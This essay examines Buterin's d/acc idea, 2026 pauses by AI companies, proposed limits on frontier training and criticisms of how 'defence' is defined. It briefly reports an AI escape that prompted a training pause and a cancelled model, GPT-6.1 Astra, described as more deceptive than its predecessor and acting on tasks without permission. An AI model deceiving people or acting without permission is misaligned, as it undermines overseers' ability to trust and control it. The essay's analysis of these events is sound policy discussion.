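AI companies began to slow some of their own work in the summer of 2026. In July, 1,386 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The signatories argued that no company or country could easily slow down alone. Like Buterin, they wanted the world to have a way to slow down before it needed one.

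| When | What the company held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold for longer |
| Late September | OpenAI: training of its most capable models | Until early October |
| About a week after that pause began | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled |
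| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, the first stage of training | At least six weeks, until January |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August pause to the Hugging Face accident and to early evidence that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities. The company used the pause to strengthen its test environments and extend its monitoring. It estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI moved safety research into the stronger test environments first, so this protective work could restart before much of the other work.

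The September pause followed the escape to the chatbot. When OpenAI resumed, it cut its most advanced training off from the internet. The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra was a separate case, because OpenAI had already trained that model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, who told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI planned to train the same base model further, so the cancellation delayed customers' access more than it delayed research.

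Amodei said that no particular incident had caused Anthropic's delay. He called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose by nearly 16% that day, though one day's trading is weak evidence about the delay's long-term cost.

These pauses show that companies can stop valuable work at short notice, but they are otherwise very different from Buterin's brake. Each lasted for weeks, covered one company, and could end whenever that company chose. Its competitors kept working. However, each company could stop the training that worried it and continue safety work, whereas Buterin's brake would stop every locked chip, including those helping researchers design vaccines.

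#### Proposals for a common limit

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September that the company might slow its development alongside other laboratories. An agreement to do this could be illegal, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Asianet Newsable's *Why Is OpenAI Pushing To ‘Pace’ AI Development* reported that OpenAI had asked members of Congress for guidance, and that Congress was considering clearer protection for companies that cooperate on safety.

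On 22 November, Pachocki proposed limits that all developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. He suggested basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a model with a perplexity of ten is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. He didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should start. Eight days later, Altman and Greg Brockman asked other leading developers to join OpenAI in promising never to build superintelligence in a way that surrenders human control, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported.

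Perplexity is easy to measure and might stay useful longer than a limit on training costs. But a company could use later training to make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text. OpenAI also wants to use other tests, which would probably matter more as companies rely more on later training.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a different kind of limit, in which companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. He argues that the size of AI's risks depends on how people build it, but he considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days and to let regulators extend the wait.

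This rule would have little effect while progress was slow and a large effect if it became very fast. If each generation of AI takes six months to build, a 90-day wait makes the cycle about 50% longer. If AI cuts the building time to a month, the same wait makes the cycle four times as long. Even if building a new model took no time, companies could complete only about four generations a year. A 14-day wait would allow 26. The rule would therefore have the most effect in the situation that people with short timelines fear, without anyone having to predict when it will happen.

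### Whether this is still acceleration

A short pause in one field is compatible with d/acc if it gives defenders time to get ahead. Suppose the most important defences need six years of ordinary work, AI lets people work twice as fast, and superintelligence is two years away. Without a pause, defenders finish only four years' worth of work before it arrives. If a two-year pause also takes away their AI, they finish the remaining work just as the pause ends. If they can keep using existing AI, they finish one year into the pause. A narrow pause is better for d/acc than Buterin's all-or-nothing brake, as long as companies can't use the exemption for existing AI to evade the pause.

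Astral Codex Ten goes further and argues that a world that slowed AI in this way would still advance much faster than most accelerationists expect, with cures for cancer by 2035 and economic growth of more than 100% a year. These figures assume that AI becomes as capable as the best human experts and stays under control, so they are a poor guide to what we would lose from a pause if AI progress stalled. But the forecast is an example of how someone can want to slow the most dangerous AI research and still expect technology to advance very quickly.

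"Acceleration" is the wrong word for what Buterin proposes for frontier AI itself. His first essay mostly described what to build. Once he accepted that some work might have to stop, d/acc became a programme for speeding up defences while keeping the power to slow one threat, frontier AI. That is closer to Bostrom's original idea, which always included both speeding up some technologies and slowing others.

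The brake fits less well with decentralisation. No single body could use it to favour a friend, but each could stop most of the world's advanced computing. Because the machines need all three signatures to restart, one body could also make a planned two-year pause permanent by refusing to sign. Engineers could reduce this risk by designing the locks to open automatically after two years, so that anyone who wanted a longer pause would have to negotiate a new one.

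## Whether the idea is too vague to guide choices

Buterin has applied the term d/acc to air filters, prediction markets, Mars colonies and limits on the world's AI chips. An idea this broad may not help anyone choose. Critics complain that nobody agrees on what counts as defence, that the meanings of "d" can conflict, and that supporters offer slogans instead of plans. These are separate problems, since a funder could know exactly what defence means and still have no plan for getting it to the people who need it.

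### What counts as defence

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, praised Buterin's essay but expected sorting technologies into offensive and defensive to be "very tricky". Asking whether a technology's owners can use it to kill people or to save them doesn't settle the matter. Many nuclear powers describe their bombs as defensive, and a country could let people die by withholding a vaccine, which doesn't make the vaccine a weapon. Nielsen thinks it is often clearer to ask whose interest a technology serves, though people who spread false rumours often sincerely believe they are helping.

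A funder can resolve the vaccine puzzle fairly easily by comparing the world with a technology to the world without it. A country that withholds a vaccine usually leaves its neighbours no worse off than if nobody had invented it, whereas a bomb makes them less safe. But a state could secretly vaccinate only its own people before launching an attack, so a vaccine is clearly defensive only if other people can get it too.

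"Defensive" can also describe a user's purpose rather than the device. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, Buterin gave Ukraine's destruction of about a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet as an example of large-scale physical defence. Ukraine was defending itself, but it used missiles and exploding drone boats, which would work just as well for an invader. Buterin himself warned that someone who starts building weapons because of one war may see a completely different war a year later. That is a good reason to judge the device rather than its first user, but the weapons in his example would then not count as defensive.

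Buterin also said in the interview that easy attack in one field need not be a disaster, because strong defence in other fields can compensate. One reader called this logic "very unclear" and asked how better computer security could make up for weak defence against disease. Computer security can help if an attacker has to steal a dangerous genetic sequence from a laboratory's computers, but not against someone who already has the virus. So a funder can't judge the world's defences simply by adding them up.

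### The comparison with freedom

Buterin anticipated this kind of criticism in *My techno-optimism*, where he replied that "freedom" also has unclear boundaries but is still a useful word. People argue, for example, about whether high taxes reduce freedom by taking people's money or increase it by protecting them from hardship. He sees doubtful cases in d/acc as a chance to understand the principle better, and accepts that a technology may play different roles over different periods.

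Any sensible definition of defensive technology would include air filters and exclude nerve agents, and a funder could spend a lot of money on cases nearly as clear as the filter. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to discard the idea altogether.

However, his example is less clear than he suggests. He calls nuclear weapons offensive and nuclear power neutral, but a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. The *d/acc* chapter of the online book *Technological Metamodernism* uses nuclear power to illustrate what Nielsen calls the "risk sign problem", the difficulty of telling whether a technology raises or lowers risk overall. Nuclear power reduces carbon emissions but can help weapons spread, and people weigh those dangers differently. The chapter warns that d/acc can become a "Rorschach test" in which people see the technologies they already liked.

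Courts have spent centuries deciding what "freedom" means in particular cases and publishing their reasons, so lawyers can often predict how a judge will treat a new one. D/acc has no such record. A funder also has a harder job than a judge, who only has to decide whether something is allowed. Suppose 40 projects each ask for $1 million and a funder has $10 million. If ten of them plainly help attackers, the funder can use d/acc to rule those out, but still has to choose among the other 30. A principle can survive many hard cases and still not provide a way to rank them.

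### When the meanings of "d" conflict

Under Buterin's 2025 definition, technology must be defensive, differential, decentralised and democratic. Applying all four criteria strictly would exclude much of what he wants, because his *d/acc* essay says that the leading projects in most of his favoured fields, including vaccines, are proprietary. But if doing well on one criterion were enough, the definition would have the same problem as his original wording, which joined the terms with "or".

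D/acc supports both speed and openness, but gives funders no guidance on how much delay to accept for the sake of openness. Suppose a company could finish a vaccine in three years but would keep the design secret, while an open project would need five. If the pandemic that the vaccine would stop has a 2% chance of starting each year, choosing the open project adds about 4 percentage points to the chance that the pandemic starts before the vaccine is ready. Some people would accept that risk to avoid depending on one company, and others would not.

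Democracy and decentralisation can also conflict. If voters elect a government that promises to read suspected criminals' messages, strong encryption lets individuals defeat a democratic decision. Buterin would probably side with encryption, but he would have to appeal to liberty, because democracy would support the government's policy. *Technological Metamodernism* calls the democratic part of d/acc its most significant unfinished business. Encryption and peer-to-peer networks spread power, but they don't help millions of people decide together which technologies to speed up. The book draws on Plurality, a programme for democratic cooperation from Glen Weyl and Taiwan's former digital minister, Audrey Tang, for an answer.

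#### Surviving and thriving

Buterin's 2025 essay widened the boundary further. He felt the hopes in his first essay were disconnected from its list of defences, so he added the axis from "survive" to "thrive" and argued that the same science often serves both. For example, some researchers suspect that viruses lingering in the body contribute to both long Covid and Alzheimer's disease. If they are right, he suggests, clearing those viruses might also be important for solving ageing. Cheap scanners that help treat tiny blood clots might also work in brain–computer links.

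This is plausible as a claim about research, and it is useful to funders because a defence that people also want in ordinary life is easier to sell and maintain. It is much less useful for deciding which technologies count as d/acc, since almost every popular invention helps somebody thrive, and Andreessen could place most of what his manifesto supports at the "thrive" end of the map.

The idea can be read more narrowly, because Buterin says in the same essay that he wants tools that are naturally more effective for building and protecting than for destroying. If every project has to meet that test, including those meant to help people thrive, the new axis does little harm. But "thrive" then plays no part in excluding bad projects, which depends entirely on the test.

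#### Eight philosophies

At the end of his first essay, Buterin explained how d/acc fits eight existing philosophies. He addressed e/acc supporters, effective altruists, libertarians, supporters of Weyl's pluralism, public health advocates, blockchain advocates, solarpunks (who imagine a green and cooperative future), and lunarpunks (who put privacy first). An idea that suits all these groups may seem to have no content.

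Agreement among eight groups isn't necessarily a fault, since people of every political party support fire brigades. It matters more whether any of the groups would have to give something up to support d/acc. E/acc supporters would have to become selective about technology, and libertarians would have to accept some government intervention. Buterin's message to public health advocates is less demanding. He offers them a long-term vision and common ground with technologists, but doesn't mention in that message that he hopes to make compulsory measures unnecessary, a goal some of them might resist.

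Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, described d/acc in 2023 as a rebranding of the left-wing libertarianism of Ethereum's community. An idea with such recognisable politics is not empty, though those politics may give other people a reason to distrust it.

Breadth has also helped Buterin build a coalition. He was pleased that Devcon's d/acc day got people from very different fields interested in each other's work. But the meaning of d/acc shifts as more people use the term. In 2026 he debated Guillaume Verdon, the man behind the Beff Jezos account, on a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*. The podcast notes describe d/acc as "accelerating more carefully" to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. That description keeps much of Buterin's politics but leaves out defence, the meaning he had told readers to start with.

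### Slogans and plans

The investors' definition of d/acc has drifted too. When Clifford launched his programme in 2024, he said societies could "blunt the spear" by banning or regulating a dangerous technology, or "strengthen the shield" by building better defences. He called better defensive technology "close to a free lunch" and suggested that missile defence could prevent a nuclear war, though Russia's response to American missile shields suggests that such defences can have serious downsides. But he did at least specify that the technology should protect people from the biggest threats they face.

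Moulange quotes a broader definition from Clifford, who describes def/acc as building "the infrastructure for the future where our values win". This doesn't specify whose values should win, or against whom, so a propaganda ministry could adopt it too. It could also cover both weapons and vaccines, since either can help values win.

A broad definition can be enough for an investor, because founders supply the plans. Clifford's launch post also asked founders fairly specific questions, such as what tools governments would need against terrorists who were much better at hacking. A health ministry writing a budget needs more specific guidance than this.

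Moulange supports def/acc and thinks it may be the most important strategy for reducing extreme risks from AI. But in 2025 he complained that nobody seemed to have gone beyond "catchy slogans" to spell out what it meant and what people needed to do. This was too harsh, since Sandbrink and colleagues had published a method for choosing technologies in 2022, and Ee and colleagues had recently set out which defenders should get which AI models. His criticism was more accurate for governments, which still had no agreed way to decide what to buy and check whether it had worked.

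Slogans can also lead people to overlook work that technology can't do. The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* criticises a "cult of the defensive", whose followers rely on innovation and neglect alliances, investigations and other work by political institutions. This criticism fits Clifford's free-lunch argument better than it fits Buterin, who wants liability laws and an international brake on AI.

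Nielsen pointed out that Buterin's first essay didn't explain how to change the market, even though Buterin argued that profit alone won't select the right technologies. Nielsen observed that the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and thought the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. Buterin's answer in 2025 was to fund public goods instead, which suits open vaccines better than the promise of large profits does. Nielsen also couldn't tell how d/acc applied to particular companies, which is a practical problem for a supporter deciding where to work.

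His largest concern was that d/acc doesn't address "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilisation and would be trivial to make once people knew how. If such recipes exist, he thinks only ignorance can protect us, so somebody must work out how to avoid discovering them. A more precise definition of defence would not provide a way to do this. Buterin has proposed a way to pause AI, but nothing similar for other research.

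### Six cases

A funder can still get more from d/acc by turning its definition into four questions and asking them of particular technologies.

| Technology | Whom does it protect, and from whom or what? | Do attackers gain as much? | Does defence arrive sooner? | Who controls it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far-UVC lamps | People indoors, from airborne microbes | No | Yes, if owners install them before an outbreak | Whoever owns the room | Answers agree, though the size of the benefit is uncertain |
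| AI bug-finding | Software users, from hackers | They can, if they have similar tools | Only where people install repairs in time | The model's developer, or anyone if it is open | Depends on missing facts |
| Open-weight frontier model | Its users, from companies and governments that could cut them off | Yes, and they can remove its safeguards | No, everyone gets it on the same day | Anyone with enough computing power | Answers conflict |
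| Protein design | Patients, from disease | About as much | Often not, because vaccines need testing and manufacturing | Many groups, since some tools are open | Answers conflict |
| Missile defence | A country's people, from another country's missiles | A country that strikes first can gain a lot | Depends on how quickly the opponent can build more missiles | A national government | Answers conflict, and also depend on the opponent |
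| Brain–computer links | Possibly humans, from losing control to AI | Hackers might read or alter thoughts | Probably not, if superintelligence comes soon | Mostly the companies that make them | Depends on missing facts, including what the threat is |

Only the lamps get consistent answers. Doubt about how much illness they prevent is a reason to pay for a trial, but it doesn't change which side they help. This is a poor result for d/acc, but most of the cases on the list are unusually hard. Many of Balvi's grants are for masks, air cleaning and tests, which are much more like the lamps.

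Whether bug-finding helps defenders more than attackers depends largely on how quickly people repair software, so more evidence would help a great deal. A funder can also change the answer by paying for repairs.

Evidence is less likely to settle the argument about an open-weight model. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Buterin and Rob Wiblin discussed whether disagreements about AI regulation depend less on AI than on whether people are more afraid of anarchy or totalitarianism. Someone who fears a monopoly sees an open model as protection from its owner, while someone who fears terrorists sees it as a weapon that nobody can recall. Both dangers are real, and d/acc includes both.

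Missile defence exposes an inconsistency in Buterin's scheme. A town can't run its own shield against long-range missiles, so national governments will always control these shields. Either decentralisation is not a strict requirement, as the 2025 definition implies, or national missile shields don't belong on his map.

Buterin uses the word "defence" most loosely when he applies it to brain–computer links. In 2025 he called them relevant to information defence because they could let people communicate their thoughts and intentions in much more detail. The same reasoning would make the telephone a defensive technology. In 2023 he had gone further and described uploading minds to computers as "the ultimate d/acc for physical security", since people could then protect themselves by making backups. But a thief could copy a backup or hold it to ransom. His better argument for brain–computer links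 is that they might keep humans involved in decisions as AI improves, which is a worthwhile aim whether or not the links count as defensive.

The questions also work better for a device with a specific use than for a whole field such as protein design, where a single answer is unlikely to be useful.

### Turning the idea into a method

Moulange proposes three steps for governments and other funders:

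1. Choose an area that matters strategically, then identify technologies within it that probably favour defence.
2. Develop those technologies sooner, faster or further than neutral and offensive ones.
3. Plan in advance how to get them to defenders, and carry out the plan once they are ready.

For the first step, he relies on Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review, which treated chemical and biological defence as an urgent research priority. Relying on the review gives a British official an immediate answer but leaves the choice with central government. Someone who distrusts governments could choose an area differently and still follow the other steps.

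He thinks people neglect the third step most. Researchers often announce that a new AI tool will speed up vaccine development without checking whether developers need it, whether it is better than what they already use, or whether they can install it in less than a month. He wants defenders to try early versions, partly so they can learn to use them well. He also points out that businesses have a natural check, because customers pay only for what helps them.

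Suppose one tool saves a vaccine team 30% of its time, but only one team in ten adopts it. Across all the teams, it saves 3%. A less powerful tool saves a team only 10%, but six teams in ten adopt it, so it saves 6% overall. A funder who asked only whether each tool was defensive would have no reason to prefer the second one.

Moulange would measure the gain with randomised trials. Researchers already run trials to see how much AI models help students with laboratory biology, and he asks why nobody does the same for expert defenders. It would be better still to test simulated attackers too, who could work on a harmless substitute. A tool that cut a defender's task from 20 days to 15 but an attacker's from 20 to five would be a bad purchase, even if defenders liked it.

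#### Matheny's questions

For the second step, Moulange recommends questions from Jason Matheny, who now runs RAND. From 2015 to 2018 Matheny directed IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies. Like similar agencies, IARPA chose projects using a standard list of questions about their aims, costs, risks and tests of success. In Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future* (2023), Matheny explains that this list ignored how competitors would respond. IARPA therefore added six more, which in shortened form are:

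- How long would a rival power take to weaponise the technology after learning about it, and how long would a terrorist group with al-Qaeda's resources in the early 2000s take?
- Would we regret developing it if somebody leaked, stole or copied it, and how much of our lead would last?
- How might foreign intelligence services misinterpret the project, and how could we reduce that risk?
- Can we develop defences before the offensive capability, or alongside it?
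- Can we design it to be harder to steal, copy or mass-produce?
- Which red teams, people who try to defeat or misuse a project, could help answer these questions?

Matheny thinks officials overestimate their ability to keep secrets because guards and locked rooms surround them at work. He would assume at least a 10% chance that somebody will steal a highly classified technology. That assumption can change whether a tool is worth funding. Suppose a secret tool would be worth $100 million to defenders but cause $2 billion of damage if an enemy stole it. With a 2% chance of theft, the expected damage is $40 million and the tool looks worthwhile. At 10% it is $200 million, and the funder should reject the tool or make it harder to copy.

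He also wants the red team to be independent of whoever runs the project, because people have little reason to look for ways to break something they have spent years building. This would be a useful check on d/acc's supporters, who may be too ready to see their favourite technologies as defensive.

#### Protein design again

Suppose a funder has to choose between two protein-design projects. One would build a better general-purpose design program that anyone could download. The other would use existing programs to develop treatments for one family of viruses. Either team could call its project biodefence. The table gives plausible answers to the questions from Moulange and Matheny.

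| Question | General design program | Treatments for one virus family |
|---|---|---|
| How soon could an enemy weaponise it? | A rival state perhaps quite soon; a terrorist group would also need a laboratory and skilled staff | A finished treatment would make a poor weapon |
| Would the funder regret it if others copied it? | Possibly, and anyone can copy it | Probably not, since copies would protect more people |
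| Could foreign governments misread it? | Perhaps, if an army paid for it | Perhaps, if the work was secret |
| Can defence come first? | Yes, if companies that make DNA learn to recognise dangerous designs before the release | The project is itself a defence |
| Can its design prevent misuse? | The developer could restrict access, but the program would no longer be open | It needs fewer restrictions |
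| Who has agreed to use it? | Nobody in particular | A manufacturer that will test the results |
| How would the funder measure success? | By comparing the help it gives defenders and a red team | By the time from a virus's genetic sequence to a tested treatment |

The funder no longer has to decide whether protein design is defensive. The treatments should come first, and the general program should wait at least until DNA companies can screen for dangerous designs. The answers also show that improving this screening would be useful, though neither applicant proposed it.

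They don't remove every difficulty. If the red team finds that the general program helps attackers very little, the funder should reconsider the order.

Neither list includes a question about who will control the result, though that concern is what separates Buterin's d/acc from ordinary defence research. If the manufacturer patented the treatments and sold them only to rich countries, the project could still do well on every question in the table. A d/acc funder should also ask who could cut off access. Matheny mentions another question, whether somebody else would do the work anyway, that is missing from both the standard list and IARPA's six additions.

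The funder would still have to decide how much delay to accept for an open design. It could announce a limit in advance, such as one year, so that applicants knew the rule and critics could challenge it. Funders could also publish their reasons for rejecting projects. Over time, these would become precedents that clarify what d/acc means, as court rulings have done for "freedom". The d/acc research group, a small project sympathetic to Buterin, invites people to question his categories openly because it expects this to strengthen the core ideas. Balvi could publish the proposals it found hardest to turn down, with the applicants' permission.
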